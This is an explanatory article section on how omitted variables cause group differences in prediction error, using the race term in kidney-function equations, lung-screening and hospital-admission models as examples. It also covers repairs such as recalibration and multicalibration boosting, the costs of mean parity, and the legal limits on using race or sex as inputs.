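Kidney function is an unusually clear case because researchers can measure the outcome directly. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area. To measure it, researchers give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Clinics usually estimate GFR from age, sex and blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when filtration is slow.

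Creatinine also depends on things other than filtration. In the studies behind the CKD-EPI equation, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. The 2009 version of the equation therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. It used race as a group indicator in place of one or more variables that nobody had identified.

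In 2021, the equation's developers tested two ways to remove race. They dropped the race multiplier from the old equation, as some hospitals had already done, and separately refitted the equation without a race term, using data from the original 8,254 people. They then compared estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 other people, and did the same for equations that use cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter. The published errors are median differences, calculated as measured minus estimated GFR. The table reverses the signs, so a positive error is an overestimate.

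| Equation | Error in Black participants | Error in others | Gap (Black minus others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 |
| Creatinine, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 |
| Cystatin C, without race | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Both substances, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Both substances, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | −3.0 |

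Refitting the creatinine equation did not change the gap in error between Black participants and everyone else. It moved about half of the error from Black participants to the others. When the developers varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed but the gap did not, much as expected from the algebra for a linear model when the groups' recorded features are similar.

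On a common accuracy measure, the groups became more equal after the refit, even though the size of the gap in signed error more than doubled. With race in the creatinine equation, 85.1% of estimates for Black participants and 89.5% for others were within 30% of measured GFR. After the refit, the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%.

In the validation data, the refitted equation's errors average roughly +2.8 rather than zero, weighting the groups by their shares and treating the medians as means. Part of the reason is that Black participants made up 31.5% of the fitting data but only 14.3% of the validation data. With a gap of 7.6 between the groups, errors that averaged zero in the fitting data would be about −5.2 for Black participants and +2.4 for everyone else, which average about +1.3 in the validation data's mix. The other 1.5 or so must come from something else that changed.

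Measurement method is a likely candidate for the omitted variable, because the studies did not all measure GFR in the same way. When the developers adjusted for this, the creatinine equation with race had no error in Black participants and underestimated GFR in other participants, but the gap between the groups did not change. If the same shift applies to the refitted equation, its estimates are nearly right for other participants and about 7 units too low for Black participants. The size of the gap is therefore much more certain than the error in either group.

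### Searching for what creatinine misses

In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for the omitted variable in data on 1,248 US adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. They had far more information than a clinic would. On held-out data, an equation using creatinine, age and sex underestimated GFR by a median of 4.0 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 0.9 in others.

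Replacing race with the percentage of African genetic ancestry worked about as well as including race. This doesn't show that the cause is genetic, because ancestry and self-reported race are so closely related that ancestry could also stand in for social and economic differences, as Hsu and colleagues point out.

They then tried measures of factors other than filtration that affect creatinine. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was 12.8% higher in Black participants than in others. The table shows how much of that difference remained after they added each measure to the equation.

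| Added to the equation | Remaining difference by race |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% |
| Fat-free body mass | 12.4% |
| Height | 12.0% |
| Creatinine excreted in urine over 24 hours | 10.7% |
| Phase angle, an electrical measure of body composition | 10.5% |
| The best combination of measures | 8.7% |

The best combination explained about a third of the difference. That figure is generous, because Hsu and colleagues searched all the combinations for the one that shrank the race coefficient most, using the full sample. Body composition evidently explains part of the difference, but fat-free mass, which includes muscle, explains very little by itself. The kidneys' active secretion of creatinine did not differ by race, so it does not explain the difference. Black participants may eliminate a different amount of creatinine through the gut, but nobody has measured this.

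At the same age, sex and measured GFR, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and other participants. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by 0.3 units in both groups, and adding race or ancestry did not meaningfully improve it.

Besides suggesting a replacement, this comparison tests the rival causes, because it uses the same people and the same measured outcome. If the measurement of GFR were biased by race, or the sample were badly skewed, the cystatin C equation should have had a gap too. Ordinary noise in creatinine doesn't explain the gap either. Average measured GFR was 47 in Black participants and 49 in others, so noise would have caused a slight over-estimate for Black participants, but the creatinine equation under-estimated their GFR. The remaining explanation is that something raises creatinine in Black participants without lowering their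 GFR. The refitting test showed what kind of variable is missing and ruled out several candidates, but it did not identify the variable.

### The effect on diagnoses

The developers of the equation applied each version to a national health survey to estimate how many US adults have chronic kidney disease:

| Equation | Black adults with the disease | Other adults with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 4.56 million (14.3%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
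| Creatinine, multiplier dropped | 5.65 million (17.8%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | 5.18 million (16.3%) | 22.02 million (10.3%) |
| Both substances, refitted without race | 4.42 million (13.9%) | 23.72 million (11.0%) |

Replacing the old creatinine equation with the refitted one adds about 620,000 diagnoses among Black adults and removes about 3.15 million among other adults. Most of these changes affect people with a GFR near 60, the threshold for diagnosis, and few affect people with severe disease. A lower estimate can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead doctors to withhold drugs such as metformin, or scans that need a contrast dye. A higher estimate can delay treatment or lead doctors to use those drugs and scans when they are unsafe.

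The level of the errors determines which counts are closest to the truth, and that level depends on how one adjusts for the different ways of measuring GFR. The dispute over race is also partly about values. Critics of the old multiplier object that race is a social category and that dividing everyone into Black and non-Black ignores the variety within each group. US kidney organisations recommended equations without race. Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from equations based on creatinine, because the estimates would become less accurate, particularly for Black patients. They favoured using cystatin C, which avoids the choice between including race and losing accuracy, although its cost and the standardisation of its measurement were still obstacles.

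## Correcting the errors

Switching to cystatin C corrects the error through better measurement, and developers should look for this kind of repair first. The table lists four repairs in order of preference.

| Repair | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the missing variable | The variable for the people in the fitting data and for everyone the model will score | Group errors and much of the individual error | Noise in the new measurement, and other omitted variables |
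| Add the group label | A label for everyone, in fitting and in use | The mean error of each labelled group | Errors for people who are untypical of their group |
| Recalibrate each group separately | A label for everyone in use, and outcomes for enough people in each group | The same, without access to the model's workings | The relative weights of the model's features |
| Apply multiaccuracy or multicalibration | Features or labels that identify many groups, and more outcomes | Mean errors, or errors at each predicted value, in overlapping groups | Errors in groups that the features cannot identify |

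### Measuring the missing variable

The next table compares the original model with two repaired versions for four 40-year-olds from the cost example in which both groups have the same ages. It assumes that the number of chronic conditions has a variance of 2 within each group, and it ignores random noise in costs.

| Person | Expected cost | Age only | Age and group label | Age and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
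| A, one condition | $2,300 | $2,400 | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| A, two conditions | $2,800 | $2,400 | $2,300 | $2,800 |
| B, one condition | $2,300 | $2,400 | $2,800 | $2,300 |
| B, two conditions | $2,800 | $2,400 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Root-mean-square error, everyone | | $735 | $707 | $0 |

Both repairs bring the mean error to zero in A and in B, but only adding the number of conditions predicts all four people correctly. However, someone has to record that variable for every new patient, and if clinics record it less completely for B, the repaired model will have a new gap in error between the groups.

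Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, gives another reason to put measurement first. Reich models a lender whose scores are correct on average in both groups, so the mean errors are already zero. Let γ be the share of the variance in applicants' true ability to repay that the score captures. An applicant with ability a, from a group with average ability μ, then has an expected score of

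γa + (1 − γ)μ

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the groups' average abilities are 0 and 1. Applicants with an ability of 1 score 0.5 on average in the lower group and 1 in the higher group. If better data on the lower group raised its γ to 0.8, its applicants with an ability of 1 would score 0.8 on average. Adding a group label wouldn't raise their average score, because the scores are already correct on average for each group.

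Reich calls the strategy "affirmative information." Reich also proves that when predictions are imperfect and one group repays less often, that group's good borrowers can have the same chance of approval as other good borrowers only under one of two conditions. Either the group's share of approvals exceeds its share of good borrowers, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for that group. Hiding group membership from the model generally meets neither condition.

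### Adding the group label

In the cost example, adding the label lowers every prediction in A by $100 and raises every prediction in B by $400. This corrects the average error in each group, but it reduces the mean squared error by only 7%, because most of the error comes from differences within the groups.

Some individuals end up worse off. The prediction for a member of B with one condition goes from $100 too high to $500 too high. If a care programme enrols everyone whose prediction is above $2,600, it now accepts that person and turns away a member of A with two conditions. The label also makes predictions depend on group membership itself, which causes new errors if the groups later change.

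These faults matter less when only the group totals need to be right. If the payment formula includes the label, an insurer breaks even on both A and B, though it could still profit by attracting the people in each group who have few conditions.

### Recalibrating each group separately

A hospital that buys a model usually can't refit it, but it can adjust the output. The simplest adjustment is to subtract each group's mean error, measured on local data, from that group's predictions. When ages are equal across groups, this gives exactly the same predictions as adding the group label to the model.

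The two repairs differ when the recorded features differ between groups. In the version where B is a decade older and the covariance of age and conditions is 0.5, the model's mean errors are +$43 in A and −$172 in B. Subtracting each group's mean error corrects the averages, but the predictions still rise by $484 per decade of age instead of $450. They are therefore $34 too high for someone a decade older than their group's average and $34 too low for someone a decade younger.

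To remove this tilt, regress outcomes on predictions within each group:

- New prediction in A = $2,300 + 0.93 × (old prediction − $2,343)
- New prediction in B = $3,000 + 0.93 × (old prediction − $2,828)

For yes/no outcomes, the usual equivalent is a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. If age is the only feature, this again gives the same result as refitting the model with the group label. With several features the results may differ, because one slope per group cannot correct a model that gives too much weight to age and too little to blood pressure.

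Small groups are the main difficulty. Shifting a group's predictions by its measured mean error also brings in the chance error in that measurement, so the shift helps on average only if the true mean error is larger than the measurement's standard error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of $1,000, a group needs more than 100 people before correcting a true mean error of $100 helps on average. Shrinking a small group's correction toward zero is a sensible compromise. The developer then needs fresh data to check the result.

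### Multicalibration boosting, step by step

Separate recalibration works for one division of the population at a time. Correcting by ethnicity after correcting by sex can bring back errors by sex. Multicalibration boosting handles overlapping groups by making small corrections in turn. In the general version of Ye and Li, it works as follows:

1. Start with any model's predictions. Divide new data with known outcomes into a calibration set and a validation set.
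2. On the calibration set, fit a simple model of the current errors, called the auditor. It can be a constant for each group, a linear regression or a decision tree. For multicalibration, fit it separately within bands of the current prediction.
3. On the validation set, multiply each candidate correction by the actual errors and average the products. Choose the correction for which this average is largest in size.
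4. Divide that average by the root-mean-square size of the correction. Stop if the result is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Otherwise, subtract a fraction of the correction from the predictions, move any probability below 0 or above 1 back to the limit, and return to step 2.

If each candidate correction is a group's mean error, step 3 picks the group with the largest product of population share and squared mean error. Step 4 then multiplies that group's mean error by the square root of its share and compares the result with the tolerance. A tolerance of $50 would therefore allow a mean error of $500 in a group that makes up 1% of the population.

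Suppose an audit covers groups A and B, as well as men and women, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows the mean error in each combination, with full corrections to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | A, men | A, women | B, men | B, women | Largest error in an audited group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +4 | +2 | 0 | −6 | −3 in B, +3 in A |
| Add 3 for B | +4 | +2 | +3 | −3 | +3.5 for men |
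| Subtract 3.5 for men | +0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.75 in B |
| After many more rounds | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Correcting B raises the error for men from +2 to +3.5, so the procedure has to repeat. In the end, all four audited groups have a mean error of zero, but every combination of sex and group is still off by 1. To find those errors, the auditor would have to include the combinations or use a tree that can split on both variables.

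### What boosting repaired in simulation

In Ye and Li's simulation, where the group features were gender and ethnicity, the choice of auditor mattered most. An auditor that was a constant within each prediction band and did not separate the groups reduced the errors only a little. Trees and linear regressions reduced both the group errors and the squared error much more. When the procedure treated the four combinations of gender and ethnicity separately, constants also reduced the group errors noticeably but did little for the squared error. Using more prediction bands made hardly any difference.

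No auditor could fully correct a group error it could not detect. Even trees barely helped when both the starting model and the auditor lacked gender and ethnicity and the procedure did not separate the groups. When only the starting model lacked these features, simple constants worked well. A developer who must use a model that ignores group membership can therefore still correct it, provided group labels are available both during correction and when the model is used.

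Each round also fits some noise, so the procedure has to stop early. Ye and Li found that the best stopping point came later with more data and depended on the sum of the steps taken, but hardly at all on the size of each step. Choosing the stopping point by three-fold cross-validation worked reliably. Stopping after several rounds without improvement did slightly worse because it requires setting aside extra data for monitoring. With constants and no group information, the overall error tended to rise after only a few rounds.

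Ordinary boosting also fits small models to the remaining errors, but it aims only to reduce the overall squared error. In one simulated design, with both boosting methods stopped at their best points, ordinary boosting had the lowest squared error, followed by multicalibration boosting and then the uncorrected model. Multicalibration boosting's loss of accuracy relative to ordinary boosting was small but could grow when the procedure divided the data into many small cells. One simulation is weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere. In Ye and Li's theory, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases.

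If a repair brings the mean error to zero in every group, the overall mean error stays zero when the mix of groups changes. Ye and Li extend this to any change in the population that the auditor's corrections can represent, as long as people with the same features keep the same average outcome. An omitted variable can break that last condition if, for example, a new clinic's patients are sicker than the old clinic's patients of the same age.

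### Reliability scores for language models

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied multicalibration to scores that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They tested this on the model Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. Earlier work had defined groups by the topic of the question. Fedorova and colleagues added groups defined by the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Another language model labeled the reasoning for these features.

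Opposite errors had cancelled out within topics. Among computer-security answers that scored 70% to 80% after calibration by topic, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, an error of +25.6 percentage points. Of the other answers, 90.6% were correct, an error of −14.2 points. These percentages imply about 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second, which gives margins of error of roughly 17 and 8 points. The errors are unlikely to be due to chance alone, although Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration.

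Adding the reasoning groups reduced the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same. On three of the four question sets, the reasoning groups alone did almost as well as topics and reasoning groups together. For those questions, most of the information missing from the uncorrected score was about how the model reasoned, with relatively little about the topic.

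The written reasoning has to correlate with the score's errors, but it doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The correction also needs labelled answers to similar questions, and Fedorova and colleagues found that each version worked best on the question set used to fit it.

### Why equal average predictions are a different goal

Some developers instead try to make the average prediction the same in every group, a target called mean parity. When average outcomes differ between groups, equal average predictions must be wrong for at least one group. The age-only cost model already meets mean parity, predicting an average of $2,400 in both A and B, but the actual averages are $2,300 in A and $2,800 in B. The repaired models predict those averages correctly and therefore fail to meet the target.

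Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give the smallest possible cost of mean parity for a predictor that does not use the group label. Starting from the best predictor, the mean squared error rises by at least

p_A p_B Δ² / R²

where p_A and p_B are the group shares, Δ is the difference between the groups' average predictions, and R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. The formula also holds for linear models, with R² taken from a linear regression.

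For a linear cost model that uses age and the number of conditions, Δ is 5 in hundreds of dollars and R² is 0.16 / 2.16, or 0.074. Mean parity would add 0.16 × 25 / 0.074 = 54 to the mean squared error, giving a root-mean-square error of $735, exactly that of the age-only model. The number of conditions is the only feature that differs between the groups, so a linear model can equalise their average predictions only by ignoring it. Mean parity would therefore undo the best repair, which is to add the number of conditions to the model.

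Removing group information can greatly reduce a model's predictive power even when the features barely reveal the group. In one simulated setting, the features explained about 1% of the variance in group membership, yet removing the gap between groups eliminated nearly all of the model's predictive power. The size of the loss depends on whether the features that separate the groups also predict the outcome.

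The main real example uses Eedi, a set of pupils' answers to mathematics questions. Of the pupils with a recorded status, 25.8% were eligible for financial support because of disadvantage. These pupils' rate of correct answers was 8.2 percentage points lower than that of the other pupils. A neural network that was not given this status predicted a difference of 4.8 points. Hounzinhin and colleagues then corrected its output to remove the predicted difference, and about 3% of that difference remained.

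If the overall mean error is zero, these figures imply that the original network over-predicted by about 2.5 points for disadvantaged pupils and under-predicted by 0.9 points for the others. After the correction, the errors are about +6.0 and −2.1 points. The Brier score rose by only 0.021 on average, but the harm comes mostly from over-estimating the pupils who are behind. Tutoring software that offers help when predicted success is low would give these pupils less help, set them exercises that are too hard, and end their practice too soon.

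Hounzinhin and colleagues also simulated tutoring decisions. Forcing the predicted gap between groups in a measure of disadvantage to zero narrowed the actual gap in all 24 settings where group membership affected learning, but it also lowered one group's average knowledge in 23 of them. Because the students were simulated, the results show that this could happen but not how often it does.

The best argument for mean parity is that the recorded difference between groups may not be real, for instance because teachers mark one group more harshly. But in that case the outcome is measured badly, and a better measure would fix the problem directly, whereas imposing mean parity means assuming that the true difference is zero.

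### The case for race as an input

Adding a label or recalibrating by group treats people differently because of their group, and for race this is controversial even when it improves accuracy. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, provide some of the strongest evidence in favour. They studied a US model that selects current and former smokers for lung scans by estimating how many days of life screening would add, based on their risk of dying from lung cancer and their life expectancy. They refitted both the lung cancer and life expectancy parts without race and ethnicity.

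| Group | Lung-cancer deaths in the test data | Predicted ÷ observed, with race | Predicted ÷ observed, without race | Change in number eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 98 | 1.03 | 0.72 | −39% |
| Hispanic American | 31 | 0.85 | 1.25 | +108% |
| Asian American | 4 | 0.80 | 1.22 | +73% |

Removing race from the model would make about 414,000 African Americans ineligible for screening. By the original model's estimates, screening would give them 18.5 more days of life on average, compared with about 14 days for the Hispanic and Asian Americans who would replace them. Predictions for White people hardly changed. In the trial that supplied the lung-cancer data, 86% of participants were White, so a model without race mostly describes White smokers' risk and applies it to everyone.

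The ratios for lung-cancer deaths are imprecise. When the model omits race, the interval for African Americans runs from 0.52 to 1.00, and the four deaths among Asian Americans are too few to tell us much. The evidence on deaths from all causes is firmer. Without race, the model predicted 10% too few deaths among African Americans, with an interval of 6% to 14%. The estimates of days gained assume that the original model is right for every group.

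Race here stands in for factors the model lacks. Landy and colleagues suggest these may include environmental exposures, menthol cigarettes and a higher intake of nicotine per cigarette. Measuring these would be better than using race, but they think including factors like environmental exposure is not yet practical. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) also kept Black race and Hispanic ethnicity among the eight predictors of their model in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*.

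Landy and colleagues also tested a compromise that keeps race in the original model's estimate of cancer risk. It calculates life expectancy both with the person's actual race and as if the person were White, then uses whichever result gives the greater benefit from screening. A shorter life expectancy associated with race therefore can't disqualify anyone. This raised African American eligibility by 13%, and nobody lost eligibility. The people added would gain 15.5 days of life on average, slightly below the usual threshold of 16.2, so the compromise deliberately gives up a little accuracy. The current version of the screening tool uses it.

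### The case against race as an input

Race is a crude social category that mixes ancestry, income, neighbourhood and experience of discrimination, and it does not show which of these apply to a particular patient. Broad racial labels also hide large differences within groups, as the PREVENT results for Asian patients showed. A model that includes race moves each person's prediction toward the average for everyone with the same label. If that average reflects poor treatment in the past, the new predictions will reflect it too. If adding race closes the gap in errors between groups, developers may also be less inclined to look for its cause.

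Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) report a worrying example in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. They trained two neural networks on emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether staff would admit the patient. The networks had the same design, but only one used race. The table compares the two networks' results for Black patients.

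| Measure | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of admitted patients the model flagged) | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Specificity (share of other patients it did not flag) | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Accuracy | 0.786 | 0.788 |

Sensitivity also fell for Hispanic patients, from 0.489 to 0.389. If a hospital used the model with race to reserve beds or speed up care, it would miss more Black and Hispanic patients who were later admitted. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to auditing models than to making predictions.

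### How both findings can hold

Adding race moves each group's predictions toward that group's recorded average. For African American smokers, the recorded death rate was higher than the model without race predicted, so adding race raised their predictions. In the emergency department, staff admitted 28.6% of Black patients and 43.4% of White patients. Adding race lowered predictions by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised them by 1.9 points for White patients. Weighted by group size, the changes across all groups nearly cancel, as expected when a label corrects opposite group errors.

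The fall in sensitivity does not show that the predictions became less accurate. The counts behind the table imply that the model with race flagged about 1,510 fewer Black patients. Staff had admitted about 735 of them and sent about 775 home, so the model gained slightly more correct classifications than it lost. Lowering the predictions for a group with a low admission rate will usually reduce sensitivity and raise specificity, even if every prediction gets closer to the true probability of admission.

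But this study checks predictions against hospital staff's decisions to admit patients, whereas the screening study checks them against deaths. Black patients may have come to the emergency department with milder problems on average, which would make the lower predictions right. But if staff sent home Black patients who needed to be admitted, adding race trains the model to repeat that mistake. The admission records can't distinguish between these explanations. Checking the predictions against later deaths or return visits would be more informative.

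The case for using race is therefore much stronger when the outcome is hard to distort and a higher prediction leads to help. It is weak when the outcome records how people treated the group. Even then, leaving race out does not reliably remove the bias, because the other features can carry it too.

Using sex as a predictor raises the same question but is less controversial in medicine. Landy and colleagues' model without race still uses sex. In criminal justice, ignoring sex made COMPAS overstate women's risk of reoffending.

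### What the law allows

The law often prohibits correcting errors by group, even when doing so would improve accuracy. Since 1991, the US Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot recalibrate a hiring test separately by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from using race or sex to decide who gets credit, although Regulation B lets credit-scoring systems use age within limits.

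US public bodies also face constitutional limits. Courts apply their strictest test to official uses of race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The test for sex is less strict. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it made the scores more accurate.

Health care has no comparable general ban on race in clinical equations. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other covered organisations, starting in May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Federal discrimination policy has changed substantially since then, so a hospital should check the rule's current status before relying on it.

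In the European Union, insurers have had to charge women and men the same premiums for new contracts since December 2012, after a ruling by the Court of Justice. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which may not rely on ethnicity, religion or health data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act is also hard to reconcile with a model that needs each person's ethnicity to make a prediction about them.

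Where the law forbids using group labels for prediction, a developer could fit the model with the label and then assign everyone its average value. This stops age from acting as a proxy for group membership, but it does not correct the group errors. In the cost example where B is a decade older, the gap between the groups' errors grows from $216 to $250, with errors of +$50 in A and −$200 in B. Measuring the number of chronic conditions would close the gap without using the label.
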